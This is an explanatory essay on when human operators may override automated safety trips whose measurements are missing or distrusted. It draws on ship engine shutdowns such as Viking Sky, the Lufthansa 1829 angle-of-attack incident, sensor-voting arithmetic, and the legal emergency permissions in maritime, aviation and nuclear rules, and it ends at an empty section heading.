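# When a human operator may override an automated safety system whose measurements are unavailable

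## Safety systems and what they do when they cannot measure

A safety system is equipment, or a fixed procedure, that acts or requires action when a measured quantity passes a limit. Gas boilers, trains, reactors and ships' engines all have them. Every safety system depends on an instrument, and instruments can fail. When one does, the system may stop something that ought to keep running, or fail to act against a real danger, and the person in charge has to decide whether to override it. An override is that person's decision to prevent, reverse or replace what the safety system does or requires. Ships' engineers, pilots, flight controllers and plant operators face such decisions, as do people who use automated monitors to supervise AI models.

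In a hypothetical case, a cargo ship is rounding a headland in a gale that is blowing towards the land. If the ship loses its engine, it will drift onto the rocks. Pumped oil keeps the metal surfaces in the engine's bearings from grinding together, and a sensor measures the oil pressure. If the pressure falls below a set limit, the safety system stops the engine before the bearings seize. The sensor breaks and its signal drops to zero. The safety system responds as it would to a loss of oil pressure and stops the engine, although the pressure may be normal. The engineer on watch can use a switch to run the engine with the automatic shutdown disabled, but she has little time to decide.

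On some ships, she would not have that switch. The US Coast Guard's rules for automated ships, in eCFR's *Vital System Automation*, prohibit an override on the shutdown triggered by loss of lubricating oil pressure. *Automatic shutdown of main engine*, an incident report from the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, describes looser rules among the classification societies, the private organisations that certify ships. Those rules let crews override automation by hand unless doing so would wreck the engine.

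### From sensor to limit to action

*Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divides this sort of equipment into sensors, a logic solver and final elements. The logic solver is the controller that compares the sensor's signal with the limit, and the final elements are the valves, motors or circuit breakers that do the physical work. In the text's example, a transmitter measures the pressure in a tank. If the pressure passes the "high high" limit, which is set above a lower limit that only sounds an alarm, the logic solver switches off the signal to a small electrical valve, and the main shutdown valve closes. An automatic protective action like this is called a trip. On the ship, the limit is a minimum, and the trip stops the engine.

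A written procedure has the same parts as a safety device. If a rule forbids a pilot to land when the reported visibility is below a stated minimum, the weather report serves as the sensor, the minimum is the limit, and the pilot does both the comparing and the acting. When a signal is lost, a device always does something, even if nobody planned it, because a valve, for instance, has to be in some position, but a written procedure may include no instruction for a missing weather report.

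### The two errors

In *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, Lundteigen and Rausand begin with two ways a safety system can go wrong. It can fail to act on a real danger, which is a missed danger, or it can trip when there is no danger, which is an unneeded trip. Broken sensors are only one cause of unneeded trips. Lundteigen and Rausand also give examples in which a detector registers reflected sunlight or a welder's flame as a fire.

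IEC 61508, the general international standard for this equipment, classes unneeded trips as "safe failures" because they put the machine in its safe state. The label fits badly at sea. According to The Maritime Executive's *ATSB Finding of a Faulty Switch Causing Engine Shutdown Changes Operations*, a 327-metre ship was leaving Port Hedland, Western Australia, on 7 February 2025 when its main engine shut down in the channel. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Erroneous switch activation led to bulk carrier engine shutdown* reports that the emergency shutdown switch for low lubricating oil pressure had activated in error while all other readings were normal, almost exactly the fault in the constructed case. The ship tracked along the edge of the channel until tugs brought it clear, and the crew later found no damage.

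Other ships had accidents after false alarms from their oil mist detectors, which sample the air inside an engine's crankcase for droplets that could explode. The Nautical Institute describes an incident in which the engine stopped one second after a false detection, too soon for anyone to intervene, and the ship struck several channel markers. gCaptain's *False Alarm Led to Propulsion Loss and Collision Between Cargo Ships* reports that the Damgracht's detector responded to water vapour left in the engine after a repair on a humid night. The engine shut down and the ship hit another vessel. An engineer cleared the sensor and restarted the engine, but The Maritime Executive's *Engine Shutdown Due to False Alarm Caused Collision with $3.4M in Damages* reports that he finished only after the collision.

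Unneeded trips and false alarms also gradually make crews stop trusting the equipment. Transport Malta's *MV Guroni Final Safety Investigation Report* (2020) describes an oil mist alarm one evening in January 2019 that the crew traced to a dirty filter. The next morning the alarm went off again, followed by an alarm for low oil pressure. The crew assumed that both were false and reset them. Treating the oil mist alarm as false might have been reasonable if it had gone off alone, given what the crew had found the evening before. But the second alarm was for a different quantity in the same oil system, which was a reason to look more closely.

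The cruise ship Viking Sky is an example of both a missed danger and a correct low-pressure trip. In March 2019 it was crossing Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, in a storm. *Supply of lubrication oil in heavy weather*, the Norwegian Maritime Authority's early notice about the accident, reported that the oil in the engines' tanks was rather low but within the set limits, and that no level alarm had sounded before the crossing. The full investigation, NSIA's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), found that there was too little oil for those seas and that the remote level measurements were inaccurate and unreliable. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pumps lost their supply, the pressure fell and the engines shut down. The ship came within about its own length of grounding with 1,374 people aboard, and the crew needed 39 minutes to get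 both propulsion motors working. The Port Hedland case should be read alongside this one, because an engineer who had dismissed the Viking Sky's shutdown as a sensor fault would have been trying to run engines that were short of oil.

It is hard to build a system that makes neither error, mainly because reducing one increases the other. A higher minimum oil pressure stops the engine sooner in a real oil failure but also stops it during small, harmless dips. A lower minimum lets the engine run through those dips, but also through the beginning of a real failure. Delaying the trip involves the same tradeoff, because a dry bearing can seize in the time the crew is given to intervene.

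Suppose a system has several pressure sensors that fail independently of each other. Each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real loss of pressure and, on any voyage, a 1% chance of signalling a loss that has not happened.

| Arrangement | Chance of missing a real loss | Chance of an unneeded trip |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, either one can stop the engine | 0.01% | 1.99% |
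| Two sensors, both must agree | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, any two must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Lundteigen and Rausand give the general rule. If the engine stops when at least k out of n sensors signal danger, the system can still stop it when up to n − k sensors fail to respond, and up to k − 1 sensors can signal falsely without stopping it. These two numbers always add up to n − 1, so with a fixed number of sensors, tolerating one more fault of either kind means tolerating one fewer of the other.

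Extra sensors can improve performance on both sides, as the last row of the table shows, but only against faults that affect one sensor at a time. For the two-out-of-three arrangement, Lundteigen and Rausand estimate the rate of unneeded trips from sensor faults as roughly 6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × T + βλ. Here λ is the rate at which a single sensor signals falsely, β is the fraction of those faults that affect all the sensors together, as when three sensors share one blocked pipe, and T is the time a repair takes. If each sensor gives one false signal in ten years, a tenth of such faults are shared, and repairs take a day, the second term, which covers shared faults, is about 75 times as large as the first.

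### Stop, continue or hand over

A measurement is unavailable when the reading is absent, or when people know or reasonably believe it is wrong. A safety system's default on loss of signal is what it does when its measurement fails. The system can stop the machine, let it continue, or hand control to a person.

A domestic gas boiler stops when its flame sensor fails. The gas valve closes because an unlit burner would otherwise fill the room with gas. A car with anti-lock brakes keeps going when a wheel-speed sensor fails. It lights a warning lamp, switches off the anti-lock function and drives on with ordinary brakes, which is much better than stopping on a motorway. Adaptive cruise control hands over to the driver. If snow covers the radar, the system sounds a chime and the driver has to manage the speed again.

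Engineers call a device fail-safe if it goes to its safe state when a fault occurs, such as the loss of power or a sensor signal. Under the Coast Guard's definition in the eCFR, the output reverts to a state "of least critical consequence", which is chosen in advance and need not be a stop. The preferred state is closed for a burner valve, and open or unchanged for a cooling water valve. For a propulsion safety trip, the device in the lee-shore case, it is "as is & alarm", meaning that the engine keeps running and an alarm alerts someone. Remote propulsion controls must hold the set speed and direction until a person takes over by hand or stops the machinery.

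Lundteigen makes the same point with examples from several industries. An oil or gas facility should usually shut down, because problems there escalate quickly. An aircraft should keep flying to the nearest airport, and a nuclear plant must keep its cooling water moving. Certain chemical plants have to keep running until a reaction is complete, because stopping partway could cause a runaway reaction.

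Stopping is a safe default only where being stopped does no harm. A boiler that shuts down leaves a cold house, but a ship whose engine stops drifts with the wind. The same engine can stop harmlessly at the quay and disastrously off the headland, yet the designer normally picks one default for both. Lundteigen concedes that the dilemma has no easy solution. Where no single state is safe in every situation, she advises choosing the one that suits the most critical operating mode. This is sensible, but it means the default will sometimes be wrong.

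The Coast Guard's preferred default would have kept the constructed ship safe only if the system had detected the sensor fault. Some transmitters force their output outside the valid range when they detect an internal failure, and a suitably programmed logic solver can then distinguish a dead sensor from low oil pressure. A plain on-off pressure switch can't signal its own failure this way. If it sticks in the "low" position, its signal is identical to that of a real oil failure, so the default for lost signals doesn't apply. The engine trips as usual, and only a person with other information could tell that the switch had failed.

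### What kinds of override there are

Two related terms are narrower than "override". A departure is an override of a written rule rather than a device, as when a pilot lands even though the visibility rule forbids it. A bypass is a planned, approved and temporary disabling of a safety system, for instance while technicians replace a sensor. The engineer off the headland may use the same switch that a technician would use for a bypass, but her action would not be a bypass because nobody has planned or approved it.

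It also matters whether an override adds or removes protection. A cautious override adds protection, as when an operator hears a bearing knocking and stops an engine that the safety system would let run. A releasing override removes it, as when the operator runs an engine that the system would stop.

Designers make it easy for operators to trigger a protective action by hand and hard for them to bypass one. Norwegian offshore platforms, as Lundteigen describes them, have emergency shutdown buttons in the control room, near the lifeboats and by the helicopter deck, and the control room's panel works even if the programmable parts of the system have failed. In railway signalling, the traffic control centre can request a train movement but cannot overrule the signalling system. The Coast Guard rules in the eCFR require a manual stop at every propulsion control position. They permit only a few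 kinds of override of the automatic trips, and each override must set off an alarm when used and be guarded against accidental use.

A releasing override needs stronger justification than a cautious one. The operator needs grounds for thinking that the danger is absent, or that stopping would be worse. A mistaken cautious override causes an unneeded stop, which in most places means lost time and money, whereas a mistaken releasing override removes the protection against a real danger. Any releasing override also relies on human judgement, and companies fit automatic trips partly because people misjudge things when they are tired, hurried or frightened.

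When a ship is off a lee shore, running the engine is a releasing override with respect to the bearings, but it also keeps the ship off the rocks. Leaving the engine stopped protects the machinery but endangers everyone on board. The two labels refer to the danger that the safety system measures, not to the total risk, so the presumption against releasing overrides applies fully only where stopping is harmless. It still applies to some extent elsewhere, because if the oil really has gone, running the engine may destroy it and leave the ship with no engine to restart.

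The engineer's rule is to stop the engine if the oil pressure is below the limit. If she knew it was below, she would have the designers' own reason for obeying, and if she knew it was above, she could call the trip unneeded and restart. Without a reading, she cannot use the pressure to justify either leaving the engine stopped or restarting it. She cannot infer the pressure from the system's default either, because a designer chose that default for ships in general, without knowing about this headland or this wind. The question is when she may override the system without knowing the pressure.

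## Checking whether the measurement is really missing

The engineer off the headland has a stopped engine and an oil pressure signal of zero. Before she can sensibly consider an override, she has to work out whether the sensor has broken or the engine has lost its oil. She wants the engine running again if the sensor has broken, but if the oil has gone, she needs to find more first.

Instruments fail in several ways, and some are much easier to spot than others.

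| What has happened | What the operator sees | Which check exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor is dead | No signal, a fault message, or a value outside the sensor's range | The system's own diagnostics; whether other instruments on the same cable or power supply failed at the same moment |
| The reading is impossible | A value or a sudden change that the machine could not produce | Arithmetic, using the known limits of the tank, pump or engine |
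| The reading is plausible but false | Often nothing odd; sometimes a value that stays still while conditions change | An independent measurement, repeated at a second level; a deliberate change in conditions |
| Two sensors disagree | Two values for one quantity | A third measurement by a different method; a search for parts that the sensors share |
| The sensor works, but people no longer believe it | Engineers silence alarms within seconds, or lower the alarm limits, and do nothing else | Another way of measuring the quantity, and a written limit to compare it with |

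A dead sensor should be the easiest to recognise, provided the equipment shows the fault clearly. The cruise ship Viking Sky, which lost all its engines in a storm in March 2019, had separate messages for a tank level outside its limits and for a fault inside the level sensor. According to the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024), both messages sounded as alarms in the engine control room. Engineers had to read the text to learn whether the problem was in the tank or the sensor, and some messages were so cryptic that engineers looked them up or asked a colleague.

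Operators can use arithmetic to spot an impossible reading, but only if they know the machine well. On 21 March 2019 Viking Sky's crew measured 4.9 cubic metres of lubricating oil in the tank of one large engine. The next day they measured 2.8. At full load that engine consumes about 0.09 cubic metres a day, so it would have needed more than three weeks to use the difference. Most of the drop occurred because the ship had been in port with that engine stopped, and roughly 1.2 cubic metres of oil that circulates through a running engine had drained back into the tank, raising the first measurement. An operator who didn't know this could reasonably have suspected a leak or discarded the second measurement as impossible, even though it was roughly correct and the tank was short of oil.

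A plausible but false reading is the most dangerous kind, because nothing about it prompts a check. A stuck sensor can sometimes be recognized because its reading is too steady, since real oil levels and pressures change when a ship rolls or an engine changes speed. If a sensor has a constant or proportional error, its reading still rises and falls as it should, but the values are wrong. To detect the error, someone has to compare the sensor with an independent measurement more than once.

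Viking Sky's history shows why. Each tank gauge calculated the oil level using a stored value for the distance between the end of its tube and the tank bottom. The tube was welded in place when the ship was built, so that distance was fixed. Yet whenever the gauge and a hand measurement disagreed, the crew or the service technicians changed the stored value until the two matched. Suppose a gauge reads 10% low. With 50 cm of oil it shows 45, so somebody adds 5 cm to correct it. When the oil falls to 30 cm, the gauge measures 27, adds the 5, and shows 32, so it now overstates the level when the tank is low. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority (NSIA) concluded that these adjustments hid one error of unknown cause behind a second error, and that the gauges seemed to go out of calibration again as soon as the level changed.

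When two readings disagree, it helps to check first whether they come from separate measurements. When one of Viking Sky's engines stopped, a screen showed the engine's oil tank as 24% full in figures but about 40% full in the picture of the tank. Both readings came from the same sensor, but the software had corrected the figure for the ship's tilt and rounded it, and had done neither to the picture. An engineer therefore could not have used the picture as an independent check on the figure.

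### Voting and shared causes

If three sensors fail independently, as in the earlier table, going by any two that agree reduces a 1% chance of error to about 0.03%. Each of the three possible pairs has a 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 chance of being wrong while the third sensor is right, and the chance that all three are wrong adds another 0.000001.

If a shared cause, such as ice or a wrong setting that a technician has copied to all three sensors, also occurs with probability 0.001, the total probability that the majority is wrong rises to about 0.0013. The shared cause then accounts for roughly three-quarters of the majority's errors. More or better sensors of the same kind hardly help. If each sensor were wrong half as often, the total would fall only to about 0.0011, and five sensors with a three-vote majority would leave it at about 0.001. To reduce the remainder, a designer needs a sensor that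 works on a different principle and lacks the shared weakness.

On the same figures, if sensors fail independently, a lone sensor that contradicts two others is right in about one disagreement in a hundred. If a shared cause typically disables two sensors and spares the third, the lone sensor is right in about one in 24. It is still usually wrong, but these rates are averages over all conditions. An operator who knows that the aircraft has just flown through freezing cloud, or that one technician serviced two of the three sensors that morning, has reason to give the lone sensor's reading more weight.

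When many sensors fail at once, the failures usually have a shared cause. Around 08:45 on the morning of the Viking Sky accident, 88 tank-level warnings appeared and cleared within two minutes. The investigators traced them to the two air-pressure sensors that all the tank gauges used as a reference. Failures with a shared cause can also trigger a false automatic shutdown, as failed temperature sensors did on the space shuttle Challenger in 1985.

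### Lufthansa flight 1829

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an Airbus A321, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich. Three small vanes on an A321's fuselage measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wing stalls and stops providing enough lift. To prevent a stall, the flight computers push the nose down when the angle passes a limit, even if the pilot is pulling back on the stick.

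Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation found that two of the three vanes had frozen in position during the climb. Both had stuck at an angle normal for a climbing aircraft, so neither reading looked wrong. The two readings also matched, so a comparison of all three favoured the frozen pair over the vane that still moved.

The frozen readings did no harm at first. But the limit on the angle of attack falls as the aircraft's speed approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, the limit fell to the angle at which the vanes had stuck. At about 31,000 feet the stall protection took effect and the nose dropped. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet a minute and lost about 4,000 feet before the crew stopped the descent. They later switched off air data units, the computers that pass the vanes' readings to the flight controls. That removed the stall protection,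 and the flight continued to Munich.

This was a releasing override, justified because the protection was responding to a stall that was not happening. The pilots also had evidence that did not come from the vanes. An aircraft flying level or climbing, well above its minimum speed, is not close to a stall.

In December 2014 the European Aviation Safety Agency issued an emergency directive that made the crew's remedy compulsory for the whole A320 family. If the nose keeps dropping although the speed is above the minimum, and pulling back on the stick does not stop it, the pilots must switch off two of the three air data units. According to the directive, in the worst case even holding the stick fully back would not stop the descent. The directive also described an earlier sign that crews could look for in the coloured bands on the airspeed display.

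The pilots need only recognise two things that they can see and feel, without finding out which vanes have frozen. That is about as much diagnosis as anyone can expect in a dive. With only one unit left, the flight computers have nothing to compare it with and revert to a mode without stall protection. The pilots must then avoid a stall by their own skill, as pilots of simpler aircraft always do.

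### Viking Sky

The Lufthansa crew faced false readings that looked true. Viking Sky's engineers had the opposite problem. Their gauges had a history of error, so the engineers came to disregard them, even when the oil was low.

The ship had four diesel generators, which supplied the electricity for its propulsion motors. One was out of action with a broken turbocharger. Each engine drew its oil through a suction pipe from its own tank underneath. The inaccurate instruments were the gauges in these tanks, which measured the oil level and could only raise an alarm. A separate control system on each engine measured the pressure of the oil reaching it, and stopped the engine if the pressure stayed critically low for four seconds.

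The tank gauges had several faults. Each gauge blew air down a tube into the oil and worked out the depth from the pressure. The manufacturer had designed the model for tanks up to 15 metres deep, but the oil here was about half a metre deep, so the uncertainty was at least 3.3% instead of a possible 0.1%. Rounding at each step between computers added more. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority put the total known uncertainty at no less than 310 litres for the smaller tanks and 353 litres for the larger ones. The software also held a drawing with the wrong dimensions for one tank, which made every reading 568 litres too low, though the shipyard maintained that this error was only 46 litres. Service technicians calibrated the sensors in November 2018, but the engineers found that the readings soon drifted away from the hand measurements again.

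The crew gradually stopped treating the level alarms as information about the oil. The alarms sounded often, particularly in bad weather, when a ship most needs a full tank. Engineers also lowered the limits. The low-level alarm for engine 1 was set at 4.5 cubic metres in February 2017, 3.0 by July, and below 2.3 on the day of the accident. Any engineer could change a limit, and the system kept no record of who had done so or why. The investigators thought the crew had probably wanted fewer alarms, which is understandable, since around 150 sounded during the watch before noon on 23 March. An open refrigerator door had the same alarm priority as an engine shutdown. The report also describes a similar case on the liner Queen Mary 2 in 2010, when an engineer who was acknowledging about one alarm a minute took no action on a series that began 36 minutes before an explosion in the electrical system.

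Because the engineers distrusted the gauges, they increased hand measurements of the oil, called soundings, from once a day to once every watch. A crew member lowered a tape into the tank and read the depth to within about a centimetre. The crew and the investigators considered the soundings more reliable than the gauges. These are the figures in cubic metres for the three working engines on the morning of the accident, with two others for comparison.

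| Engine | Remote gauge | Hand sounding | Level when the ship was new | Minimum in the shipyard's drawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 5.3 | 5.04 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.8 | 6.72 |
| 4 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 5.04 |

The crew were right that the gauges read low, by between 0.3 and 1.1 cubic metres. But even by the tape soundings, the tanks needed filling: the oil was at roughly half its level at delivery and well below the shipyard's minimum. The oil circulating in the running engines accounts for only part of either gap.

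The crew recorded the soundings as normal because they had nothing to compare them with. The minimum oil level appeared in a table on the last page of a six-page drawing, and the investigators thought the engineers probably did not know of it. That minimum was meant to keep the oil clean, and the tanks needed more oil to keep the suction pipes covered in a rough sea. When the investigators asked what the normal level was, some of the engine crew gave a percentage, some gave a volume, and others could not answer. In June 2016, engineers on a sister ship had asked the engine manufacturer, MAN, the same question, and MAN referred them to the shipyard. The company managing the ships knew of this exchange but issued no guidance until after the accident.

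The first low oil level alarm of the voyage came in the early hours of 22 March, and an engineer acknowledged it after two seconds. Four more followed for engine 4 on the morning of the 23rd. Each cleared within a minute, and nobody mentioned them when the watch changed. At 13:17 the crew logged the heavy-weather checklist as complete, including an item on optimising the oil levels, but they had added no oil since leaving Tromsø two days earlier.

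At 13:37 a different instrument, the pressure sensor on engine 4, registered low oil pressure, and the control system began shifting the electrical load to the other engines. The engineer on watch acknowledged the alarm, and it cleared. Eight minutes later engine 4 shut down, followed within seconds by engine 2. The crew restarted engine 2 at 13:56 without adding oil. Less than three minutes after that it stopped again, together with engine 1, and the ship lost all propulsion and steering. About a thousand alarms registered in the next ten seconds.

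The pressure really had fallen, because the pumps had drawn in air. SINTEF Ocean, a Norwegian research institute, simulated the oil in one tank using the ship's recorded motion and found that the pipe would have been exposed at about the time the shutdown signals began. With the tank filled to the highest level that MAN recommended, about 20 cm of oil would have covered the pipe throughout.

The engineers concentrated on restarting the engines, which kept shutting down because the pressure was still low. They began pumping oil into the tanks at about 14:12, which was 14 minutes after the blackout and 27 minutes after the first engine had stopped. Engine 2 was supplying power again at 14:22. Five minutes later the ship drifted over a rock charted at a depth of ten metres. Both propulsion motors were running at 14:37, 39 minutes after the blackout. By the end of the evening the crew had added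 3.2 to 4.4 cubic metres to each tank, roughly doubling its contents. The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority noted that the screens had displayed the low pressure from the time of the first shutdowns. It attributed the delay partly to stress and to a drill programme that had never covered a blackout without a standby generator.

The investigation report's account and analysis do not discuss whether the engineers could or should have overridden the low-pressure shutdown, and none of its recommendations concerns an override. It does describe how they handled a different trip, which could stop the propulsion motors when the propellers came out of the water and sped up. The chief engineer controlled the motors by hand to prevent this, and an electrician stood by to reset the trip whenever it operated. That kept the ship moving without disabling the protection. Running the engines through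 the low-pressure trip would have been much riskier. MAN told the investigators that even a brief intake of air can cause a pressure drop that leads to severe engine damage, and these were the only engines the ship had left. Filling the tanks was the better remedy, since the ship had a storage tank of oil on board.

The Norwegian Maritime Authority, which regulates Norwegian ships, rejected two of the investigators' conclusions. One was that the design of the oil tanks broke the international safety convention, SOLAS, which requires engines to keep working while a ship rolls to 22.5 degrees and pitches to 7.5. The shipyard, the classification society and SINTEF Ocean each ran simulations, and in all three the suction pipe took in air within those limits. The classification society considered the episodes negligible. The regulator holds that the tanks comply, and notes that the ships have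 had no loss of oil pressure since they began sailing with fuller tanks. That is good evidence that fuller tanks prevent a repeat in ordinary storms, but much weaker evidence about rolls of 22.5 degrees. Viking Sky was rolling about 10 degrees when its first engine stopped, and the shipyard argued that a cruise ship of this size would never roll to 22.5.

The other dispute was over the broken generator. The investigators argued that without it the ship lacked the reserve power the rules require and should have stayed in port. The Norwegian Maritime Authority replied that the fourth engine's tank was also short of oil, so the blackout would probably have happened anyway. The investigators accepted that this was possible but did not think it excused sailing. Neither dispute affects the account of the shutdown, since both bodies agree that the engines stopped because the tanks held too little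 oil.

### What distrust of an instrument requires

Viking Sky's engineers had good reason to treat the level gauges' readings as unavailable, but not to distrust the pressure sensors, which belonged to a separate system with no history of unreliable readings. They also knew the oil level, because they measured it by hand every watch. An operator who says a reading is unavailable should be able to name the instrument and the fault, and say whether anything else on board measures the same quantity.

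Doubting an alarm also does not reduce the danger. Suppose a tank is dangerously low on one voyage in twenty, and a poor alarm always sounds when it is low but also sounds on half of the other voyages. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the tank is low rises from 5% to almost 10%. The alarm is wrong about nine times out of ten, and a crew would soon learn to distrust it, but each time it sounds they have more reason to check the tank than before. It is a mistake to treat such an alarm as a sign that all is well, however unreliable it is.

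An inaccurate gauge can still be useful if the size of its errors is known. Engine 4's gauge showed 1.9 cubic metres on the morning of the accident. Even if an engineer had assumed it was reading 1.1 too low, they would have estimated that the tank held 3.0, still far short of the minimum.

A crew that distrusts a gauge therefore has a duty to measure the quantity some other way and compare the result with a limit. The engineers on Viking Sky took the measurements conscientiously but had no means of comparing them with a limit. After the accident, the managing company revised the form that engineers fill in at the change of watch so that the minimum level appears beside the space for the sounding. NSIA also recommended that the company review the whole gauge system and fit one that crews can trust, since hand measurements every few hours are a poor substitute for a working alarm.

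The engineer off the headland doesn't have time to wait for soundings taken once a watch. She might look at a mechanical pressure gauge on the engine, if it has one, and check whether the pressure fell gradually past the alarm limit before the trip or dropped suddenly to zero. If a second gauge shows normal pressure, she has a reading. If it shows none, she should believe it and find out why the oil pressure is gone. The measurement is truly missing only if she has no other way to measure the pressure before the ship reaches the rocks. She then needs to know whether the rules let her run the engine without it.

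## What the rules allow in an emergency

Suppose the engineer off the headland has made those checks. The ship has no second gauge, the recorded pressure fell to zero instantly, and she can see no leak. She thinks the sensor has failed but can't prove it. Whether she may run the engine anyway depends partly on the rules. Safety rules allow for emergencies, but in very different ways, and they were not always written with someone in her position in mind.

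Ships' officers may depart from a written rule under Rule 2(b) of the international collision regulations, pilots in the United States under section 91.3(b) of the federal aviation rules, and US nuclear plants under section 50.54(x) of the rules of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The ship safety convention, SOLAS, instead permits the override of a device, the automatic engine shutdown, so it is the closest of the four to the engineer's problem.

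### What each permission covers

Many of the 1972 collision regulations for ships determine which of two vessels must keep out of the other's way. Under Rule 2(b), mariners must take account of special circumstances "which may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". In *General Prudential Rule*, Austin traces the provision to 1864 and finds that it requires both special circumstances and immediate danger. He writes that many court cases have failed because only one of the two was present.

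Rule 17 shows why an officer might want permission to depart from the rules. When two powered ships are crossing and may collide, the one with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side is the give-way vessel and must keep out of the way. Rule 17 requires the other ship, the stand-on vessel, to keep its course and speed, so its officer may have a duty not to turn even as the give-way vessel gets closer. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action. It must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel cannot prevent a collision alone. Both exceptions are part of Rule 17, so the officer does not need to rely on Rule 2(b) to use them.

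SOLAS regulation II-1/27.5 requires main engines to have an automatic shut-off for failures, such as loss of the lubricating oil supply, that could rapidly lead to complete breakdown, serious damage or explosion. The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, may permit arrangements for overriding the shut-off, but the regulation does not specify when an engineer may use them.

A US nuclear plant operates under a licence that includes technical specifications, a list of limits and of actions that operators must take when equipment fails or a reading passes its limit. In an emergency, Section 50.54(x) lets the licensee, the company that holds the licence, take "reasonable action" contrary to these specifications. It may do so only if the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and no action allowed by the licence that would give adequate or equivalent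 protection is "immediately apparent". The same tests appear in *Facility licensee requirements*, in the newer Part 53 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

In an in-flight emergency requiring immediate action, Section 91.3(b) allows the pilot in command to deviate from any rule in Part 91 "to the extent required to meet that emergency". Part 91 contains the general operating rules for flight, such as the minimum visibility for landing, the duty to follow air traffic control instructions, and right of way.

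| Permission | How near the danger must be | Compliant alternatives | Who may act | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision Rule 2(b) | Immediate | The departure must be necessary, so no compliant action can have been enough | Whoever is navigating the ship; the rule names no rank | No listed exclusions, but the duty of good seamanship continues |
| SOLAS II-1/27.5 | No test for using the override | No test | The flag state permits the override; the regulation names nobody on board | No exclusions in SOLAS's own list; national and classification rules add some |
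| 10 CFR 50.54(x) | An emergency in which the public needs protection immediately | None that would protect adequately may be immediately apparent | The licensee, with at least a senior operator's approval | Anything except licence conditions and technical specifications |
| 14 CFR 91.3(b) | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action | No express test, but the pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires | The pilot in command | Rules outside Part 91 |

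The difference between "necessary" and "immediately apparent" matters to someone who is short of information. If an operator at a nuclear plant departs from the licence, and engineers later discover that an obscure valve would have solved the problem within it, the operator may still have acted within the permission, because nobody could have been expected to see that option at the time. The wording of Rule 2(b) makes no such allowance. On a strict reading, an officer who departs from a collision rule when a lawful turn would have been enough has departed unnecessarily, however hard it was to see the alternative.

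### How courts read Rule 2(b)

On the evening of 19 January 2002 the oil tanker Allegiance was entering Puget Sound, in the north-western United States, where federal law requires an escort of two vessels. The three captains agreed by radio that two tugs would go ahead at about 12.5 knots and the tanker, at about 15 knots, would slowly overtake them and pass between them. All three vessels set their autopilots to the same heading. The autopilots held that heading but did not correct for wind and current, so the tanker and one tug made frequent adjustments. The other tug, the Sea King, made none and drifted towards the tanker's path. The tanker's captain became uncomfortable and radioed the tug's captain to ask whether he was all right, and he said he was. Shortly afterwards the vessels collided, and the tug nearly capsized.

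The tanker's operator, Maritrans, admitted that its ship's conduct would ordinarily have broken two collision rules, one requiring an overtaking vessel to keep clear and the other requiring a vessel to slow down if necessary to avoid a collision. But Maritrans argued that neither rule applied because an agreed manoeuvre was a special circumstance. The trial court accepted this argument, but Judge McKeown (2006), writing for a federal appeals court in *Crowley Marine Services Inc. v. Maritrans Inc*, rejected it. She read Rule 2(b) as covering only circumstances that make a departure from the rules necessary to avoid immediate danger, not merely unusual ones. The tanker's captain had testified that he saw no risk of collision, so he could hardly have departed from the rules to avoid one.

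American court decisions from 1908 and 1925 supported Maritrans by treating a tug and the ship it was helping as a special case. McKeown declined to follow them because they predated the present regulations by decades and conflicted with the wording of Rule 2. She also reasoned that the overtaking ship can usually keep clear more easily than the ship ahead, even when the ship ahead has agreed to the manoeuvre. She cited an earlier decision that put the burden of proof on a vessel that departs from the rules, and another that limited any departure to what was necessary.

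The UK Supreme Court took a similar view in a case about the container ship Ever Smart. On a clear night in February 2015, the ship was leaving the port of Jebel Ali, in the United Arab Emirates, along a dredged channel. The tanker Alexandra 1 was approaching the channel entrance at one or two knots to collect a pilot. For 23 minutes, the compass bearing from each ship to the other hardly changed. If another ship gets closer and its bearing stays the same, the two ships will probably collide. The Ever Smart and the Alexandra 1 collided just outside the channel.

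The tanker Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on her starboard side, so under the crossing rules she had to give way. The trial judge and the Court of Appeal held that those rules did not apply, because only the narrow channel rule, which requires ships to keep to the starboard side, governed the encounter, and because the tanker's course had varied too much to count as crossing. As part of their case in the Supreme Court, the tanker's owners relied on Rule 2, arguing that good seamanship could justify setting the crossing rules aside or could replace them.

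Lords Briggs and Hamblen (2021), in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd*, called this use of Rule 2 misconceived. They said the owners had confused Rule 2(b) with a court's decision that a rule does not apply to a whole kind of situation. Such a decision frees every ship in that situation from then on. Rule 2(b) excuses one ship's limited departure on one occasion, and only if the departure meets "the stern test of necessity to avoid immediate danger". They quoted a textbook on collision law, which requires clear proof that obeying the rule would have caused the danger, and action consistent with good seamanship. They also held that a ship on an unsteady course, like the tanker, can still be crossing. The test is whether those on board each ship can reasonably see that the two are approaching on a steady bearing.

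Both courts could be strict about departures because the law interprets the ordinary duties with some common sense. Briggs and Hamblen discuss a sailing ketch crossing the Bristol Channel in the 1920s. A strong current was sweeping her sideways, and she altered her heading substantially from time to time to avoid missing her destination. The court held that she had kept her course, since her course was the one she needed for her purpose. By the same reasoning, a stand-on vessel may slow down to pick up a pilot. Briggs and Hamblen add that the purpose must be reasonably apparent to the other ship. In cases like these the officer needs no emergency permission, because the rule, properly understood, already allows what good seamanship requires.

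### Whether the permission should be wider

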